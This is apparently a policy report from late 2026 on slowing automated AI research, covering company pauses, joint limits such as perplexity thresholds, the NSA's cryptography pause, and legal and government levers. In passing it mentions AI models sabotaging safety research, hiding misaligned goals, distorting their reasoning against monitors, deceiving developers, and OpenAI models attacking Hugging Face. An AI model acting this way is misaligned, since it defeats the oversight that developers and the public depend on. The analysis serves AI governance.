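The half-month pause of half the loop would gain about a week. In that time, safety researchers could do an extra week's worth of work at their old speed, or a month's worth if they worked four times as fast. The company could also give them the chips that its other researchers had stopped using.

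AI can already do some of this research. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems, working on their own, found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts had.

But safety research may not speed up as much as other AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect a self-sustaining acceleration to come first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. Some safety work is easy to check, including finding security flaws in a monitoring system. It is much harder to check whether a model is hiding misaligned goals. AI might therefore speed up security work several times over while barely speeding up the research that would show whether a model is safe to use.

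The company would also rely on models whose safety is in question. According to Chan and colleagues, nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to oversee other AI. Having people check the results would limit how fast the research could go, but without those checks a misaligned model could sabotage the work.

A delay can slow safety research if safety researchers lose access to the model along with everyone else. They would have more time, but would work at the speed they had before the model. A company can avoid this by letting safety work resume first, as OpenAI did in August, but it then has to keep that work from also improving the next model.

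Defences that depend on the physical world will benefit least. Chan and colleagues give the example of vaccines. AI might design one quickly, but people still have to manufacture, distribute and administer it, whereas a virus spreads by itself. A week's delay gives a vaccine manufacturer about a week, however fast AI research is moving. Software defences could keep up better with attacks, though organisations often take time to install them.

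## Can one company slow down on its own?

A company can slow down on its own for a few weeks, as OpenAI did in August 2026. But pausing alone delays the world's next dangerous model by at most the company's lead over its nearest rival, and in late 2026 the leading companies were almost level. A longer delay would require several of them to stop together, and they haven't agreed on when to stop or who would check that they had.

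In arguing against pausing alone, Anthropic assumes that a rival is close enough to take the lead, is less careful, and wouldn't slow down too. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a pause does less harm than Anthropic fears or achieves more than it expects.

### How large are the leads?

Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly level. In late November, Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026) gave both companies the same model score, 174. Google is close behind and sometimes ahead. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first on its index in October, when only selected users had access. Its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Google's next model third, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. These rankings leave out models that outsiders can't test, so a company could have a larger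 lead than they show.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are Chinese and some months behind.

When some companies pause, the first dangerous model is delayed by the length of the pause or by the gap to the first company that keeps going, whichever is shorter. As an illustration, suppose companies A and B are level, C is one month behind them, and the best Chinese developer is six months behind. Those that pause stop all AI research for nine months, and the others continue at their usual pace:

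| Who pauses for nine months | Delay before anyone has the dangerous model |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| A and B | 1 month |
| A, B and C | 6 months |
| All four | 9 months |

When the leading companies are equally advanced, one that pauses alone gives governments no extra time unless its rivals slow down too. This is the strongest part of the collective-action argument.

A company that slows down on its own can still reduce risk. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 2% chance of losing control of a model in a given period. If one of them stops, the chance that at least one company loses control falls from 5.9% to 4%. The benefit is smaller if the company that stops was the safest, and the pause could increase overall risk if that company loses influence over the others' safety practices.

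Short pauses also don't seem to make a company fall behind. OpenAI slowed down in August but was level with Anthropic in November. Its leaders later wrote that it had also paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If that date is right, OpenAI paused twice within about two months and still kept up.

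Even if the American companies slowed down together, their lead over China would limit how long they could wait. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A lead of some months is too short for that, so Chinese developers would have to slow down too. Amodei thinks the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz notes that Amodei also supports three bills that would help restrain China, including one on chip security.

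Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He therefore thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary.

### Who would take the lead?

If Anthropic paused alone, the lead would pass to OpenAI or Google DeepMind, which aren't the industry's most careless companies. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. The companies with failing grades would matter more if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all paused for a long time.

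Jacob Coxon spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. When he resigned from Anthropic in September, he said both companies were more focused on beating each other and global competitors than on safety, Fortune (2026) reported. His is only one person's account, but it weakens an argument Anthropic could make, that the differences among the leading companies still matter.

### Do rivals follow the leader?

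Some rivals train their models on the outputs of the leaders' stronger models, a practice called distillation. In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), a US official said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If Chinese developers' progress depends heavily on distillation, which means training on the outputs of stronger models, they would slow down somewhat when the leaders did, because they would have no better models to copy. Delaying a release would then be more useful than it looks, because rivals couldn't train on the new model's outputs.

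Rivals also copy safety practices, at least ones that are easy to adopt. GovAI counts 11 companies that adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first in 2023, and notes that such frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators (outside experts with access similar to an employee's) in September 2026, and OpenAI announced its own in November. The White House had recommended similar steps between the two announcements, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main reason for OpenAI's decision.

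Companies also copy each other when they loosen their restrictions. The Future of Life Institute points out that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

There is less evidence that a visible pause makes others pause. Amodei said he decided that the industry must slow down because AI research had accelerated since the summer and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. So the attack influenced him more clearly than OpenAI's pause did. OpenAI published a proposal for shared limits within hours of Anthropic announcing its six-week pretraining delay on 30 November, but no rival appears to have postponed a training run in response.

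A six-week delay may be too short to signal much. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026), so investors evidently didn't expect it to do serious damage. Many members of the public were suspicious, and InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), whose title means "I really hope Google crushes them", collects hostile comments on both companies' announcements. One commenter thought the companies wanted government protection before they had to compete with Google, open models or China. A pause that cost the companies more money would be harder to dismiss as self-interest.

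### The case for slowing down anyway

Anthropic could slow down considerably more than it has before falling far behind. Using a model of AI progress, Lifland estimates that if a company waited 14 days before using each new model for research throughout the acceleration, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about four weeks later. If the company instead waited the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for legislation, the delays would be about two months for the first milestone and three and a half to five months for the second.

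The pretraining delay gains much less time. Lifland's median estimate is that it postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Because other research continues, the delay is equivalent to stopping about 5–7% of the development loop for six weeks.

Critics who want a full stop think these measures are inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that AI might need six more generations of Claude once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most twelve weeks. According to InfoQ, Amodei argues in defence that even 14 days prevents the tightest form of self-improvement, in which a new model starts work on its successor as soon as its training ends.

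Even a pause that gains little time could influence governments. GovAI thinks a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious and might have led others to address the collective action problem. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the concern is genuine, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. The option to restart weakens the claim that a pause permanently gives up the lead, but whether a company or country could restart in time would depend on how quickly it noticed that the talks had failed.

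Another objection is that Anthropic and OpenAI help create the race that they give as a reason not to stop. In *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, describes a vicious cycle in which companies loosen their commitments and then develop AI faster, and the faster pace gives everyone a reason to loosen their commitments further.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist describes the same pressure (Pachocki, 2026). He writes that OpenAI directs its research towards self-improving AI because it believes this is "the only way to remain at the frontier", though he doesn't think greatly accelerating this research is the right collective choice, especially in the short term. Anthropic and OpenAI can each cite the other's speed as a reason to keep up. Neither can stop the race alone, but both contribute to its speed.

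On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster, so the number of signatures doesn't show how many people want Anthropic to pause.

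Twelve days later, Amodei defended the strategy that the statement had attacked. He wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He answers the charge that Anthropic never sacrifices anything, but concedes that it makes the race faster.

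### Proposals for joint limits

Companies could avoid the problem of pausing alone by agreeing to stop at the same point. OpenAI proposed several such agreements in autumn 2026.

On 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards existed. The same day, OpenAI admitted it didn't yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026).

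Three days later, OpenAI's head of global affairs proposed industry standards that companies could start building without waiting for governments (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He wanted these to begin with monitoring for misaligned behaviour. He also called for shared rules on when development should slow or stop, and for mandatory national requirements for the few companies building the most capable models.

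On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they present these limits as a way to keep people in control. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding. Companies could raise the limits as safeguards improved and people became more capable.

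Pachocki had already suggested on 22 November that perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss, could serve as a measure. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December.

| Proposal | What would trigger a limit | Who would check | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pachocki, 6 September | Too little confidence in alignment and monitoring | Auditors, government agencies or international bodies | A threshold |
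| Lehane, 9 September | Shared safety standards | Independent assessors | The standards themselves |
| OpenAI, 30 November | An agreed level of ability, possibly measured by perplexity | Nobody named | An outside check |
| Kaplan, 4 December | Something broader than pretraining loss | Evaluators embedded in the companies | A measure that both companies accept |

The September proposals describe who might enforce a limit but not where the limit would be set. The November proposal comes closer to setting a definite limit but leaves each company to measure itself.

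### The dispute over perplexity

A model predicts text one fragment at a time, and its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of its average loss per fragment. According to The Rupture Brief, GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's own code was about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when that loss reached about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1, which means GPT-3.5 was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments.

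Under Pachocki's proposal, companies wouldn't cross a first limit until they had reached a specific milestone in monitoring their models. The trigger would be a number that a company can track during training, before anyone uses the finished model for research, so it could take effect earlier than most of the companies' existing thresholds.

Kaplan first objects that the companies' numbers aren't comparable, because each measures loss on its own code. A company with repetitive code would get a lower loss from the same model. The loss also depends on how a model divides text. Kaplan puts GPT-4o's loss at about 0.904 per fragment. If another company's system split the same code into 20% more fragments, the loss per fragment would be about 0.75, even if the model were no better at predicting the code as a whole. That drop is enough to make a model at GPT-4o's level look like one that can solve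 open problems.

Outside evaluators could fix much of this by testing every company's models on the same secret text and measuring loss per character. They would have to keep the text out of training data, and companies would have to let them test unfinished models.

The second problem, that pretraining loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, is harder to fix. Kaplan expects companies that reach a pretraining limit to do more reinforcement learning, which he warns may be more dangerous.

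Pachocki's own September essay supports that warning. Pachocki writes that a model with generally aligned thoughts can learn to distort them if it is trained enough on very hard goals. But the essay also includes a good argument for limiting pretraining. Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning, so monitors have less to read. Much of what reinforcement learning adds comes through written reasoning, which monitors can at least partly check.

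A joint limit would probably need both companies' measures, because each covers a danger that the other could miss. Pretraining loss would track what a model can do without visible reasoning, and a broader test would track what reinforcement learning adds.

Some limits would avoid most of this dispute. Lifland favours capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector could measure that without judging how capable a model is. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait would also start automatically, but someone would have to decide which new models were significantly more capable.

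### Who else would have to join?

An agreement between only OpenAI and Anthropic would buy little time if Google kept going. American companies also face legal risk if they agree on a pace. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrict competition. The consumers allege that the companies agreed to slow AI, and their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, while Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

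The lawsuit's allegations are unproven, but they give companies a reason to prefer separate voluntary slowdowns, such as those Pachocki hoped for, to a formal agreement. These are easier to start but also easier to abandon. A law would solve both problems for American companies. GovAI argued in March that if Anthropic believed in the collective action problem, it should push harder for regulation, and Amodei has since proposed legislation that includes limits on pace.

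China would still be outside such a law. In July, Altman proposed a US-led international forum to set standards and guard against unsafe racing (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology. That gives outsiders a reason to join, but a Chinese developer only a few months behind might decide it doesn't need access.

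## What could be finished within months of a trigger?

Within three months of a trigger, a company could restrict its staff's use of the model, pause some training runs, extend its existing monitoring and get a limited outside review. A government could test the model, warn its allies and ask companies to stop a particular kind of research. New laws, agreements between states and better security for the model weights would take longer, unless the work had already begun.

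Anyone responding to a trigger may have less than three months, because at the pace described in OpenAI's Critical indicator, a new generation of models could arrive every four weeks.

### What a company can do within days

A company can restrict access to a model almost immediately, because it only has to change permissions. OpenAI restricted work with Astra the day after its finding about the model's hacking ability. Deciding which work may continue takes longer. A company whose agents do most of its research also has to find every automated process that uses the model.

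Stopping a training run is about as quick. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so they lose only the work done since the last copy. Most of the expense comes from the waiting, which lasted weeks for some of OpenAI's runs in August.

A company can probably give chips to its safety researchers within days too, if the researchers have experiments ready to run. No company has published how long such a move took. Suppose a company moves a fifth of its research computing power to safety work for three months, and research speed is proportional to the square root of computing power. Its other research then runs at 89% of its previous speed, which delays the next model by about ten days.

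A company can tell a government in a day if it knows whom to tell. But it may wait much longer, since neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind sets itself a deadline.

### What depends on an earlier start

OpenAI could extend its monitoring of Astra within a day because it already had a monitoring system. A company with monitoring gaps as large as Anthropic's were in the summer would need months to reach full coverage, even if it decided to do so on the day of the trigger.

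Outside reviews vary just as much in length, from Apollo Research's three days with Astra to METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. A company could get a quick review within a month, but a thorough one might arrive after the next model does.

Finding a reviewer takes time as well. In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI safety. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that they have until 31 December to hire an external auditor and until 31 January to have minimum internal standards for safety controls. The accord sets no date for the auditors to finish. On that schedule, a company that began looking for an auditor on the day of a trigger could spend three months hiring one.

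Some evidence cannot be collected afterwards. To show that AI has doubled the speed of research, a company needs records of how fast research went before. Without them, a reviewer has to rely on people's memories or on benchmarks designed for something else.

Going from SL3 to near SL4 security probably takes more than a year, so a company that starts at the trigger can't finish within months. New legislation is no faster. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect about a year after it was introduced, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect about a year and a half after passing the legislature.

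### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

The best precedent for a fast government response comes from mathematics. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had reported them "promptly" to the US government. The companies are keeping the exact dates of the discoveries secret, so outsiders can't calculate how long the researchers took to report them.

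The private response took months. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that talks between the administration and the companies began in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. They told the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects the government's own, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the Commerce Department.

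The NSA then asked the companies to stop. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, describes pauses at all three. Anthropic has been in "a holding pattern" since October, and Google's work nearly stopped in November. VandeHei is less certain that every company complied.

The public response took four days:

| Date | What happened |
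|---|---|
| 2 December | The NSA called for an immediate speed-up of the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Eight technology companies backed it |
| 2 December | The NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 3 December | Britain's cyber agency, after a briefing from the NSA, had confirmed the discovery to the Financial Times |
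| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their models had found the weaknesses. The director of national intelligence published a statement the same day |

*OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the British agency's chief technical officer calling the discovery new and valid. So a second government had vouched for the finding within days of the public warning, while its details were still secret.

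The messages were confusing, though. Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic had published an unrelated theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the threat was, and that the price of bitcoin plunged. An official eventually felt the need to tell people they didn't have to hoard food.

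*OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) points out that neither the companies nor the government had named the affected standards or said whether the discoveries weakened them slightly or broke them. Replacing the old encryption will take much longer than warning about it. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027. The American and British authorities' wider goal is the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

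Officials could at least recommend a remedy, because the US standards agency had started looking for post-quantum methods in 2016 and published its first finished standards in 2024. The NSA was already holding operators of national security systems to a deadline of 1 January (Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The agency therefore only had to tell people to carry out an existing plan sooner, whereas nobody has a comparable plan for automated AI research.

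### Would the same request work for AI research?

The NSA apparently got three competitors to stop the same work within a few months, without a new law. That is encouraging for anyone worried that a company would have to pause alone. Asking each company separately also means competitors don't have to agree on a pace, and the consumers suing them under antitrust law object to that kind of agreement.

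But cryptography is a small part of what these companies do. They could pause it for two months and keep building models, so the pause did little or nothing to slow the development loop. A request to stop automating AI research would affect their main business, so they would have far more reason to refuse.

The NSA also has an unusually strong claim to a role in code-breaking. OpenAI's Sam Altman called encryption "a little bit of special case" because of the government's interest in it, and said officials were right to decide who sees such work and when. He might not give them the same authority over how fast OpenAI improves its models.

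Even this limited pause has critics. One of Reuters' sources put Anthropic's delay at nearly two months and noted that, by some estimates, China's models are only 90 days behind. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, expects the NSA's effort to fail because foreign companies will do the research instead: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Anthropic and OpenAI likewise argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

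Soghoian's objection is weaker for AI research. A small foreign team might find a flaw in an encryption method, but training a leading model takes a very large number of chips, which governments can count and sometimes withhold. The objection still applies to a developer that already has the chips.

The NSA is now considering stricter rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. According to Geo News, Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A similar clearance rule for AI research would slow the loop considerably, because the companies employ many foreign experts and clearances often take months. It would also keep out some good safety researchers.

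### What governments can already do

**Testing.** A government institute can run prepared tests on a model within days of getting access. Thorough testing takes longer, as the UK AI Security Institute's unfinished work on Astra showed. VandeHei reports that the US NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them. He also says the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but doesn't name them.

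If VandeHei is right, this is probably the strongest brake any government now has on an AI company. It isn't clear whether the brake applies to internal use or only to release.

**Intelligence.** Governments can share warnings quickly, as the NSA did with Britain. In June 2026, intelligence agencies jointly warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems might be close. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they said, as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. After a trigger, the most useful intelligence would be specific, such as which foreign group was trying to steal the model and how.

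**Security help.** VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models by attacking them. Within weeks, its experts could probably find weaknesses in a company's defences and the company could fix some of them. Shielded buildings and new chips would take longer.

The Commerce Department can restrict exports by sending a company a letter. In August 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its most powerful AI chips to China, with immediate effect. A similar letter might stop a company from moving a model's weights abroad. US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national in the US as an export, so a letter could also take some researchers off a project. But it wouldn't stop the remaining staff from training the next model.

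**Emergency powers.** In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to require AI companies to report on their largest training runs. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to implement this. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. This suggests a president could demand information within about three months. No one has tested whether the same law would support an order to stop training, and a company would probably challenge such an order in court.

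**Talks.** A leader can propose talks in a phone call, but even a first meeting may take months. Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva the following May but announced no agreement. A joint limit on AI research would be much harder to negotiate, because each side would want a way to check that the other was complying.

### What the law already requires

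Three sets of rules cover the companies' safety frameworks:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | In force since 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Companies that sign the Code write one, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
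| Internal use | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months | Similar summaries | Assess risks during development as well as at release |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Power to order a pause | None | None | Can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |

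SB 53 makes a large developer's published framework legally binding, but this may not enforce a promise to pause, because the developer writes the framework and can change it. If the change is material, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A company could therefore remove a promise before it applied, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

The company also chooses what to put in the document. OpenAI left out its halt clause, which appears only in its Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI describes as including "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". California could more easily enforce the weaker document, the one without the clause. It might still be able to act if OpenAI made misleading statements about the risks.

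The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, less than 2% of the reported cost of training GPT-4. The penalty might deter a company that cares about its reputation, but it wouldn't outweigh the commercial value of several months' lead.

None of these laws requires a company to report that AI has doubled the speed of its research. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, but it doesn't cover faster progress. The summaries of internal risk come closest, but if each generation took four weeks, about three could arrive between one summary and the next.

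New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version dropped the ban, which in any case would have covered only release.

The EU's rules go furthest. Its Code is voluntary, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. They promise to go ahead with a model's development (including training), release or use only if they themselves judge its risks acceptable. If the European Commission has serious concerns, it can ask a company to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue.

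That could be expensive enough to change a company's plans. But the Commission's clearest powers are over models on the European market. A company could withdraw a model from Europe and let its researchers in California keep using it, and it is doubtful whether the rules apply to a model used only inside the company.

The US federal government relies on voluntary commitments. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the September accord as continuing a self-regulatory framework. If an American official wanted a company to stop training next week, the most realistic option would be to ask, as the NSA did.

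### How long each action takes

The times below assume that the company or government starts on the day of the trigger. The times for security help, action by the European Commission and moving chips are estimates without a direct precedent.

| Action | Time needed | Who can order it | Does it slow the loop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict staff access | About a day | The company | Yes, if researchers lose the model |
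| Pause selected training runs | Hours to days | The company | Yes, by the share of research that stops |
| Extend an existing monitoring system | Days to weeks | The company | Slightly |
| Move chips to safety work | Days | The company | Somewhat |
| Get an outside review | Days to eleven weeks, plus up to three months to hire a reviewer | The company | Only if work waits for the result |
| Notify a government | About a day | The company; the law requires it for some incidents | No |
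| Test the model at a public institute | Days for a first look, months for thorough tests | The government, usually with the company's consent | Only if internal use waits |
| Share threat intelligence | Days | The government | No |
| Help find and fix security flaws | Weeks | The government, with the company's consent | Slightly |
| Stop one line of research by request | Weeks to months | Nobody; the company can refuse | Yes, if it covers AI research |
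| Restrict exports by letter | Days after the decision | The US Commerce Department | Indirectly |
| Restrict a model in Europe | Probably months | The European Commission | Very little |
| Hold first talks with another state | About six months | National leaders | Not by themselves |

The actions that slow the loop most are also among the quickest to take. The company decides whether to take them, though, and loses research time if it does. Governments can act quickly on information and security but have much less power over training.

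### Preparations that would make the list longer

Outside review would benefit most from preparation. If reviewers already had contracts, access and a running record of the pace of research, they could update an existing assessment instead of starting an eleven-week one. The evaluators now working inside OpenAI could become reviewers of this kind. The White House accord's auditors could too, if the companies gave them a deadline and access to models before release.

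Companies could also decide beforehand which work stops at a trigger. If they listed every project and agent that uses the best model and set a rule for each, they could cut access without interrupting safety research. They could practise by cutting access to a weaker model to find out what breaks.

If companies had to tell a named agency within, say, 48 hours of a trigger, governments would have the whole response time instead of whatever was left when they found out. The cryptography episode suggests agreeing on the public message too. Officials had months of private warning and still confused the experts, partly because two separate discoveries became public in the same week. For research automation, the companies and the agency could agree in advance on what to disclose about the speed of progress and what to keep secret.

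Legislators could give an agency the power to order a short pause when a defined trigger is met. Such a law would probably take a year or more to pass and take effect, but an official could then use it within a day. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model for research would go further, because it would apply automatically. The drafters would have to define the trigger clearly enough for an outsider to check whether it has been met, which none of the three companies has managed.

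Work on security and diplomacy needs to start earliest. A company could build a small secure site of the kind Nevo recommends. To prepare for talks between states, engineers could develop and test a method of checking how many chips each side is using for AI research. They can do this before any government is ready to negotiate, just as they developed post-quantum encryption years before the NSA needed it.
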